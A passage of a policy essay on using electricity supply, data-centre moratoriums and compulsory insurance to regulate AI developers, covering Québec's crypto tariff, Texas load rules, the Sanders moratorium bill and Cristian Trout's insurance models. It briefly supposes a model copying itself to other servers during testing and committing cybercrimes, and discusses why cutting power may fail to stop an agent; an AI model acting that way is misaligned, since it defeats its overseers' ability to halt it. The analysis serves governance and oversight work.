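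A government can reward compliance with a faster connection only where it is able to speed connections up. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, and a safety certificate won't get one built sooner. The government could give a compliant project priority for the transformers that do arrive, but this would delay the projects ahead of it. Where a government has frozen all new connections, developers can't get one by complying.

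The model does not cover a site that loses power after opening, but its revenue figure allows a rough estimate of the loss. A month's shutdown would forgo nearly $200 million, while each month of a year-long delay costs about $46 million. Delay costs less because it mostly postpones income, and because developers often take delivery of the chips late in construction. In a shutdown, the chips are already installed and lose value while idle. Threatening to cut power to an operating site may therefore be several times more powerful than threatening to delay a new one, if anyone can carry out the threat.

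### Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners

Québec already has a rule that ties the terms of electricity supply to what a customer's computers do. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the province's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, created a separate class for blockchain customers in 2019, after Hydro-Québec, the state-owned utility, had received new requests for more than 18,000 megawatts. (A blockchain is the shared record of transactions behind a cryptocurrency, and miners earn money by running the calculations that add to it.) The Régie gave the new class 300 megawatts.

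The class has its own tariff, Rate CB, which covers customers with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for this use. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out the tariff's current and proposed terms. The utility can order a miner to cut its demand to 5% of its peak over the past year, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If the utility can't reach the miner's representative, it treats the miner as having refused. Any electricity the miner uses above that limit costs one Canadian dollar per kilowatt-hour, about 23 times the 4.324 cents that large miners pay for their authorised consumption.

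The penalty gives a miner a strong reason to switch off, but it might not move an AI company. By the Carnegie figures, a 100-megawatt AI site at full capacity takes in about 270,000 US dollars an hour. Ignoring the order would cost it 95,000 Canadian dollars an hour. If money were the only sanction, the site would be better off running and paying the penalty.

Hydro-Québec's page for applicants says that a new mining project of 50 kilowatts or more needs the Québec government's authorisation before it can sign up for the rate. Miners must also pay the full cost of their connection works, according to Hydro-Québec's *Structure of medium-power Rate CB*. A customer that got its connection for another purpose can face different charges if the utility finds it mining within five years. An AI condition would need similar declarations and penalties.

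Conditions on AI developers would be harder to check. Rate CB applies to equipment dedicated to cryptographic calculations, and an inspector can recognise much of it by sight because it does nothing else. A rack of Nvidia chips looks the same whether or not the developer has tested its model. A utility can identify what kind of computing a customer does, but it would need outside help to judge how carefully the customer does it.

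Rate CB also shows how conditions on electricity can give way to a shortage of it. In November 2022 the utility asked the Régie about suspending allocation of the rest of the miners' block, and the Régie ruled on a provisional suspension the following January, according to Hydro-Québec's *Québec’s blockchain industry*.

Hydro-Québec now wants to roughly triple both the energy price and the peak-demand charge for large miners, with discounts for existing customers until March 2028. It has also proposed a separate rate for data centres above 5 megawatts, averaging 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what large customers pay now. Projects of that size must already go through a selection process.

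The Québec government tried to steer the regulator's decision on both rates, and a court stopped it. Provincial law lets the government inform the Régie of its economic, social and environmental concerns, which the Régie must take into account. In January 2026 the government used this power to issue two decrees, which named a minimum price for miners and indicated that the data-centre price should reflect the cost of new electricity supplies. The Régie has always used the average cost of all supplies. On 26 October Judge Elif Oral of the Superior Court annulled both decrees. She held that a concern may influence the regulator but may not fix the result in advance, according to Droit-inc's *Jusqu’où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l’énergie?* (2026).

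The miners had also argued that the government wanted to destroy their industry. Judge Oral rejected this and found that the law allows a government to try to limit energy-hungry industries whose benefits it considers modest. The problem was that the government had used a decree to dictate terms to the regulator. A Québec government that wanted AI-safety terms in a tariff would probably have to change the statute, because a decree imposing them could fail for the same reason.

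The rates are still undecided. BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026) reports that the utility is still seeking them, and the Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) shows that hearings were to continue in December.

### Green power in Ireland and Singapore, shutoff equipment in Texas

Ireland and Singapore set conditions that a data centre must meet before it gets power. The Irish regulator requires new data centres to provide new renewable generation as well as dispatchable generation, meaning plant that can run on demand. Singapore's government takes applications for a limited amount of data-centre capacity, at least 200 megawatts in its current call, and may grant more to projects that use new kinds of green energy. The government could add a safety certificate to the criteria without changing the procedure.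 Ireland's rule is less helpful as a model, since a data centre with dispatchable generation on its own site is harder to switch off.

Texas has gone furthest on interruption because of its blackouts in February 2021. During a long freeze, the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), did not have enough power to meet demand. It ordered load shedding, in which utilities deliberately cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. At the worst point, they had cut at least 10,500 megawatts. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told the trade publication Utility Dive that millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

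In 2025, Texas responded to the growth of large electricity users with Senate Bill 6, which has the state's Public Utility Commission write the connection rules for sites above 75 megawatts. The commission may lower that threshold, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Applicants must disclose their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in Texas. Sites of this size that connect from January 2026 must have equipment that lets utilities disconnect them during load shedding.

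The law also gives ERCOT a milder power to have large sites told, before or during a grid emergency, either to reduce their demand or to start their backup generators, provided those generators can carry at least half the site's load, according to a Texas Legislature analysis of the bill. ERCOT must first give reasonable notice and use up nearly all the other reserves it can buy on the market, the law firm Butler Snow notes. Both responses help the grid equally, but switching to generators doesn't help an AI regulator, because the site complies without stopping any chips.

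When a data centre plans to connect beside an existing power station, the Texas commission can impose conditions, such as a duty to use less power when the grid is under stress. But if the commission doesn't answer in time, the arrangement takes effect automatically, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An AI agency under a similar rule could approve a site by default if it missed the deadline.

The bill may also encourage companies to buy backup generators, which would weaken an AI shutdown. McGuireWoods, another law firm, advises that large users will need to consider the higher risk of curtailment when they design their backup generation. A company that expects the utility to cut its supply more often has a reason to buy more generators.

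Nobody wrote these rules with AI safety in mind. Texas can physically cut off power but doesn't distinguish between careful and reckless developers. Québec distinguishes between kinds of computing but relies on a charge that an AI company could afford. An AI condition would need Texas's ability to cut off power, a classification at least as detailed as Québec's, and a legal basis that neither has. Kazakhstan set a rougher precedent when its state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage. That at least shows that a power company can single out one kind of computing when the state backs it.

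### After the utility cuts the power

If a utility disconnects a data centre with full backup, its chips may keep running. Batteries power them until the diesel generators start, and sites commonly store enough fuel for a day or two, with more available by tanker lorry. An hour-long cut may therefore only use up some of the operator's diesel.

Not every site has that much backup. A training job saves its progress at intervals and can resume after an interruption, so an operator may decide that generators for the whole site aren't worth the money. Other sites have a second power source that runs every day. The Abilene site gets some of its first-phase power from gas turbines, and xAI's Colossus in Tennessee uses roughly 460 megawatts of them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Permanent generation on that scale can keep running without the utility as long as it has gas.

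To be effective, a shutdown order would have to cover the batteries, generators and fuel deliveries as well as the grid connection, and prevent the machines from restarting automatically when power returned. Large data centres usually have emergency power-off controls for fires and electrical accidents, and a person at the site could use them. Depending on how the site is wired, however, they may shut down a hospital's records along with the dangerous model. Some local building codes let officials disconnect a building to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. These powers were written for hazards such as faulty wiring and fires, and it is doubtful whether a dangerous model in a sound building would qualify.

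An off switch also has to be protected from attack. The TRITON malware interfered with the safety systems that shut down dangerous industrial processes, which shows that attackers already take an interest in such equipment. An attacker who could reach a remote switch for a large data centre might use it to cause an outage or disable it before an emergency. A switch that works only by hand is harder to attack, but somebody has to be on site to use it.

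Cutting power to a data centre stops the computation there, but the model's file stays on the storage drives, and evidence held in the machines' working memory may be lost. The agent may also keep running. If the agent that bid for the holiday room lost its connection to Abilene, OpenAI could send its next request to another data centre that runs the same model. To stop the agent by cutting electricity, officials would have to shut down every site that could handle its requests, and some of those sites may be in other countries.

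## The case for halting data-centre construction until AI laws pass

Cutting off electricity works on one site at a time, and officials need a legal ground for each cut. A moratorium, a legal halt to new construction or new grid connections, applies to every new site at once, without anyone having to show that a particular developer broke a rule. Supporters see building permits as bargaining power because AI companies want to build quickly and Congress has been slow to regulate them. If nobody may build until Congress acts, the companies lose money each month it delays and may start asking for laws they would otherwise resist.

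Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on data-centre construction in December 2025 to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Britschgi 2026, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*). More than 200 groups, including Florida faith groups and Texas physicians, made the same demand that month, according to Common Dreams. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to impose one. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls the moratorium a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill in June.

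### What the bill would halt, and what would lift the halt

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, as Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate, would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading one, from the day it became law.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool their hardware with liquid. By the power figures given earlier, 20 megawatts is enough for about 6,800 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and eleven of those chips with their servers would bring a rack to 20 kilowatts. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and corporate data centres can meet the same test. She says AI made up only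 about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met all of these conditions:

| Subject | What the new laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
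| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate |
| Labour at new data centres | The sites create union jobs with strong labour standards |
| Bills and public money | New sites don't raise consumers' electricity bills and receive no government subsidy |
| Environment | New sites don't worsen climate change or harm the environment |
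| Local control | Affected communities can approve or reject a site |

Only the first condition governs AI models. The second concerns AI's economic effects, and the other four would make equal sense for other industrial plants, such as aluminium smelters.

Congress would also have to include a clause in one of these laws expressly ending the moratorium. Judges would then not have to decide whether a statute ensures the future of humanity. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so the conditions bind legislators politically more than legally.

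The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The reports would have to cover finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The bill doesn't require them to cover who uses the chips or whether anyone tested the models, which a safety regulator would most want to know.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start on enactment, before the United States had those laws. Probably no other country would have them either, so at first the ban would cover nearly the whole world.

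### The halts that took effect

Congress has not passed the bill. Several governors ordered halts in 2026, and Singapore had paused new data centres earlier, but none of them cited AI safety as a reason.

| Place | Legal instrument | What it halted | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Executive order, 14 July 2026 | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes an environmental study, which the governor expects to take about a year | Utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents |
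| Texas | Governor's directive, 3 August 2026, and letter, 21 September | Approvals to join the main grid, then environmental permits | Until the grid operator finished an audit; environmental permits resumed in November | Information needed to keep the grid stable |
| Oregon | Governor's directive to state agencies, 2026 | Unapproved requests to use or buy state land | Until 1 July 2027, unless the governor or legislature acts sooner | Water, power and infrastructure costs |
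| Singapore | National pause | New data-centre development | 2019 to 2022 | Energy and land use |

New York's order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research. It also exempts projects whose state applications were already complete, and it doesn't affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. In June the legislature had passed a broader one-year halt, which would have covered data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's stated concerns, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026), did not include what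 AI models might do.

Texas was a bigger surprise, because Governor Greg Abbott had courted the industry. Data centres accounted for about 90% of 474 gigawatts of new power requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott told ERCOT, the main grid operator, and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre trying to connect. Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026) lists the audit's subjects as power, water, public incentives, community impacts and ownership. Ownership would interest an AI regulator too, but the list does not include models or safety tests. Bavto's *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (2026) explains that the order did not ban construction, and that existing sites and projects outside ERCOT's grid could carry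 on.

In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Campaigners then noticed that the state was still clearing some construction permits through an automated system, and the environmental regulator suspended those permits and shut the system down. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permitting resumed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT had not published its findings, which are due on 10 December. The regulator has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to Politico, as cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following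 Abbott pause*.

Oregon's halt is narrower because Governor Tina Kotek used her existing power over state property. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said in KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026), and she asked the legislature to do more. The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* bases the case on costs to residents. In Maine, both chambers passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

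Towns and counties have moved faster. A tracker that counts local measures, from regulations to outright moratoriums, had 28 by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, Lansing (2026) reports in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*

### What voters were asked

Polls show broad opposition to local data centres, but they do not measure support for the Sanders bill, since people can oppose a data centre near their home and still want it built somewhere else. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Lansing cites a Public Policy Institute of California survey in which more than three-quarters of Californians opposed new data centres in their region.

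Siena came closer to the policy in June, when it polled New Yorkers on "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York", in the wording given by the Rockland County Business Journal. To test support for the Sanders bill, a pollster would have to ask instead whether construction should stop until Congress regulates AI, and preferably mention the bill's other conditions.

### The opponents' case

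In CBS News' *Gov. Healey signs executive order on new Massachusetts data centers*, Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, answers complaints about bills by saying that the industry is "100% committed" to covering its full cost of service. He adds that data centres hold health and banking records and support schools and remote work. If companies keep their promise to pay, much of the stated reason for the state halts disappears. This is a problem for anyone hoping that the halts will lead to AI laws, because a developer could satisfy New York or Oregon by paying for its power and water without testing any models.

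Opponents also argue that a halt in America would help China. The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said any moratorium on AI development "would be idiocy" and would let China move faster. The bill's own findings lend him some support. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring a slowdown, but only if other countries slow down too. The bill would stop American construction first and use the export ban to put pressure on other countries.

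That pressure might work on countries that depend on American chips, but it would probably have less effect on China. China already faces export controls and, Purser argues in Asterisk, has responded by working towards its own supply. She would rather use America's lead in chips to secure an international safety agreement than to persuade other countries to adopt American labour policy. Competition with China is an argument against any rule that slows American developers, but it is a stronger argument against a moratorium than against a safety test, because a moratorium also slows developers that would pass the test.

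In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept the local complaints, but they object that AI companies may be happy to have their critics busy with planning disputes. The companies can withstand the loss of many sites. Campaigns mostly defeat early, speculative proposals that might never have been built, while well-funded projects go ahead. In Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, local officials voted down a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the settlement let them build it.

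Schneier and Sanders argue that AI companies want to capture the value that whole industries now create, from software to law and medicine. They estimate that the market for business software alone is worth about twice what American companies are spending on data centres in 2026. They want direct state regulation of AI, taxes on AI computing, and publicly controlled AI as an alternative to the companies' products. They also suspect that smaller models running on phones and laptops will reduce the need for central data centres. If so, withholding building permits would put less pressure on the companies.

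Their evidence is stronger against site-by-site opposition than against a national moratorium. A developer can sue one township or move to the next, but neither would help much if federal law stopped construction nationwide.

### Who would feel the pressure

A construction halt would leave existing AI systems running. Under the Sanders bill, companies could still train new models and run agents on machines already installed at sites such as New Carlisle and Abilene.

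The ban on upgrades could matter more over time. The bill doesn't define "upgrade", but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old racks with newer ones might be illegal. If so, American computing capacity would stagnate as the chips aged. Otherwise, companies that already have data centres could keep installing better chips while companies without them waited.

A halt would favour companies that already own data centres. Computing would become scarcer, so they could charge more for it, and new competitors couldn't build their own. New York's exemption for completed applications also favours whoever filed first. The largest companies would still lose a great deal, since much of their investment this year is for expansion, but a start-up with no data centre would be worse off than Google.

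The halt would affect careful and careless developers alike, as a shortage would, so it would give them no reason to be more careful. Because it would end with a vote in Congress, it could influence only how developers lobby.

If the Carnegie estimate scales up, a year's delay would cost a company planning a gigawatt roughly $5.5 billion. That would give it a strong reason to want the moratorium lifted, but it might lobby for repeal instead of AI laws. Repeal would let it resume building without federal review, union labour or wealth-sharing, so each condition in the bill makes repeal more attractive. A moratorium with pre-release review as its only condition would give companies more reason to accept AI laws.

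Supporters can reply that governments rarely adopt precise rules until a blunt measure makes the present situation intolerable. Some evidence comes from Texas, where Abbott announced within weeks of ordering the audit that several big companies would comply with his standards for data centres, according to Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals*. Pennsylvania tried a gentler approach, offering faster permits and tax incentives to developers that met the governor's standards. Its House voted 134 to 68 to put them into law, but the Senate did not act.

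In Massachusetts, by contrast, Governor Maura Healey set rules for data centres without imposing a moratorium. She now requires those above 25 megawatts to meet state standards and every project to win local approval first, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Order Requires Local Approval, Benefit Agreements for Data Centers*. The Texas standards covered the same subjects as the state's audit. Neither state's experience suggests that a halt over water and electricity will produce rules on AI models.

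The Sanders bill might do better because it names AI review as a condition. A reader replying to Purser's essay defended it as coalition-building, arguing that it introduces people worried about their bills or jobs to the idea that AI itself could be dangerous. Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties.

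New Mexico may soon offer a better test of whether a halt strengthens the rules that follow. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office until the state has safeguards, and legislators are discussing a halt of perhaps 18 months. The rules under discussion include making data centres cover their own energy costs. When Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", but she now worries about its popularity. In KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), she accuses new supporters who had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, of adopting the idea to dilute it.

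## The case for insurers as regulators of AI

An insurer pays when a client causes harm, so it has a commercial reason to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, whereas a moratorium stops both. It can charge careless developers more, make them change their practices as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure them. Developers have to take those terms seriously if the law, customers or lenders require insurance.

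Insurance can also make a developer more careless, since somebody else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout (2025) models this trade-off in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, although he states that the company did not fund the article. In his model, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and safety work increase a developer's care by more than the cover reduces it. If courts and markets already led a firm to take the right amount of care, an insurer could not improve on it. The case for insurers therefore starts with the reasons AI developers take too little care.

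### A precaution the firm won't buy

One cause is that a firm can't lose more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. The following example uses invented figures.

A hypothetical developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. It could halve that chance by spending $80 million a year on precautions such as better security for its models. This would cut the expected loss to society from $200 million a year to $100 million, so it is worth the money. But the firm would be bankrupt after paying $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. The precautions would save it only $25 million a year, so it doesn't spend the $80 million.

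Now suppose the law makes the firm insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. (A real insurer would add its costs and a profit.) The premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the firm spends $80 million on the precaution to save $100 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution, since otherwise it charges $200 million either way.

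| Who bears the cost | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it, including the $80 million | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 million | $180 million | Take it |
| Uninsured firm | $50 million | $105 million | Decline |
| Insured firm whose insurer can see the precaution | $200 million | $180 million | Take it |
| Insured firm whose insurer can't see it | $200 million | $280 million | Decline |

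Insurance is worse than no insurance when the insurer can't see what its client does. Suppose a different precaution also halved the chance of disaster but cost only $20 million. The uninsured firm would buy it to save $25 million, but the insured firm wouldn't because it would save nothing.

The premium can be wrong overall and still reward care, as long as the discount for care is right, a point Trout also makes. If the insurer charged $300 million without the precaution and $200 million with it, the firm would still save $100 million by being careful.

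The example leaves out future profits, which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose. On these figures, a firm would take the $80 million precaution even without insurance if it had more than $16 billion to lose in assets and expected profits combined.

Trout cites evidence for the effect outside AI. Studies of environmental damage found that firms with little to lose took less care, and a 2019 study of drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower found that compulsory insurance helped.

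### Rare disasters and everyday mistakes

Customers already give developers a reason to fix many AI failures. A developer whose chatbot invents refund policies may lose business to a more reliable rival even if nobody sues, so an insurer can add little. Developers win few customers by preventing catastrophes that hurt third parties, and Trout expects insurers to help much more with these. He means rare, sudden accidents costing over $100 million, such as a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

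Developers have other reasons to neglect such accidents. They are racing for market share, and a company that spends a year on a remote danger may fall behind. Rivals can benefit from safety research that one company pays for. An accident at one developer would damage every developer's reputation, so each bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Founders of technology start-ups also tend to be more confident than other people, and Trout suspects that the founder willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is also the one who most underestimates the danger.

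An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins the AI race. The law also requires it to plan for rare events. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

The record of pollution insurance fits this expectation. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large releases, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Policy size may partly explain this, since industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention.

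Insurance covers only accidents, though. A company can't insure itself against its own fraud, so Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police." Liability insurance also works only if somebody is legally liable for the accident. If thousands of agents from different companies together set off something like the flash crash of 2010, nobody may be able to show which developer caused it. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changes. Until then, their liability insurers would not have to pay for these harms and would have no reason to prevent them.

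### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Much of today's AI cover is accidental, because ordinary liability policies don't mention AI and so may pay for harm it causes. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and that insurers haven't priced it. They cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

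Insurers have started to remove this cover with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers and published a set of generative-AI exclusions in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the main ones. CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a general liability policy if generative AI was the source. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes injury and damage caused by generative AI from separate cover for products and completed work.

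ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is worded broadly and applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lawyers cited in MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* say that in insurance law this phrase requires only some causal connection. The broker Gallagher gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that leads to a structural failure. Under an exclusion like CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay even if an employee had checked and approved the drawing.

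The standard definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That seems to include the language models that run agents. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers' definitions explicitly name autonomous agents. As of July, according to Insurance Journal, there had been no leading court case on how far any of these clauses reach.

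Insurers file new wording with state regulators before using it in the ordinary market. The proposed start date for the standard forms was 1 January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by 31 July, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and that 2,369 of them were in force. A record in force means that an insurer can use the clause in that state, but doesn't show how many of its policies contain it. Verisk's vice president of liability told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms.

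Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. The exclusion removes coverage for claims over almost any use or development of AI from policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

Trades Coverage found no replacement cover from insurers in the ordinary state-supervised market, but some companies sell specialist products. In 2025 Trout listed the start-ups Armilla AI, Testudo and AiShelter, along with his own employer and the established companies Chubb and Munich Re. Their products covered only small and medium accidents affecting customers. From conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

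### Why an exclusion doesn't enforce a rule

The exclusion applies however thoroughly a developer tests its agents, so the developer can't regain cover by behaving well. More usefully, cyber insurers often refuse cover unless the client adopts multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The client then knows what it must do to get cover. Trout suggests that insurers could likewise require AI companies to protect their models against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads.

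An exclusion does remove moral hazard for a wealthy company, which must then pay for its own accidents. But a judgment-proof company without cover is in the position of the uninsured firm in the table, and it declines the precaution.

An insurer that excludes AI risks could offer to remove the exclusion for clients that pass an audit. Some insurers may have a commercial reason to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that blanket exclusions could make policies less attractive now that businesses use AI for so much, and that some insurers may cover the risk for an extra premium.

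To price AI cover, insurers would need to know more about what they are covering. In a new market they usually sell small policies, wait for claims and then adjust. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents. They cite figures showing that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims come from systems that few people still use. They want insurers to test agents before covering them, much as a security company tries to break into a client's network, and to monitor them afterwards with help from the companies that supply the models. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which set standards for the new hazards of electricity.

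Trout and colleagues believe companies could buy AI cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry builds this system together. The co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several work for companies that would profit from such a market, and not all of the co-authors endorse every claim.

They also warn that a single defect could bring claims from thousands of businesses at once, because three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. A hotel chain could then insure against its own mistakes in setting up a booking agent, but not against a fault in the OpenAI model underneath. Only an insurer covering OpenAI itself would have a reason to examine OpenAI's safety work.

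### A compulsory policy for frontier developers

Developers who underestimate a danger won't choose to insure against it, and insurers dislike covering a fast-changing risk with no claims history. Trout therefore wants a law that compels developers to buy cover and, if necessary, insurers to sell it.

| | Broad mandate, which he opposes | Narrow mandate, which he supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
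| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small product accidents | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the named catastrophes |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with a high credit rating, and no subsidiary that covers only its parent |

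Under the broad mandate, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes from coverage, sell many small policies and wait for claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. If Google did this, no outsider would examine its models.

Under the narrow mandate, existing insurers probably wouldn't offer enough cover, so Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market won't take. The mutual would be cheaper for developers because it would return any surplus to them, and they could lend it engineers who understand the models. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so it could fund safety research without a rival insurer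 benefiting.

On the invented figures from earlier, the premium saving on $2 billion of cover would not be enough to persuade the firm to take the precaution. The precaution would cut its premium by $10 million and save it $25 million on its own assets. The total, $35 million, is less than half of what the precaution costs. The firm would need about $11 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself. With a $2 billion policy, the insurer would have to rely mainly on inspections and conditions.

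If developers can't operate without cover, a monopoly insurer could also shut down a company by refusing to insure it. But an insurer that had to accept every developer would lose its strongest threat. The law would need to establish when the insurer may refuse and who hears the developer's appeal.

### Whether the largest developers need insurance

Based on what insurers have sold so far, Trout estimates that private insurers could cover one company for at most roughly $20 billion. The largest property and liability policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, but they also need it for other claims, such as those from hurricanes, fires and lawsuits.

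Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so each could pay $20 billion itself. Their assets are also many times the $16 billion that the firm in the example needed to have at stake before it would take the precaution unaided. Trout had argued earlier that the AI industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that firms cannot pay all the damages they owe, and he admits that this finding surprised him.

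He thought start-ups were more vulnerable. In mid-2025 he expected that a $20 billion claim would plausibly bankrupt companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI if their investors panicked. Anthropic and OpenAI are now much larger, so the concern about judgment-proof developers applies more to smaller ones. But a high valuation is not cash, and it could collapse after a disaster, when the company would need to raise money.

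Even Alphabet might be unable to pay the damages for a loss far above $20 billion, but private insurance would hardly help, since $20 billion of cover would pay only 2% of a $1 trillion loss. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues look to a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backing and catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest for taking the risk that they will lose their money if a disaster happens.

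The case for making Google buy insurance therefore rests on the race for market share, the industry's shared reputation and overconfidence. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. This supports his view that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem, but it also gives reason to doubt that premiums would influence them. At the 6% to 10% he mentions for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If having $20 billion at risk doesn't change a chief executive's behaviour, a premium of that size probably won't either, though an inspector who could withhold compulsory cover might.

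### What cyber insurers have managed

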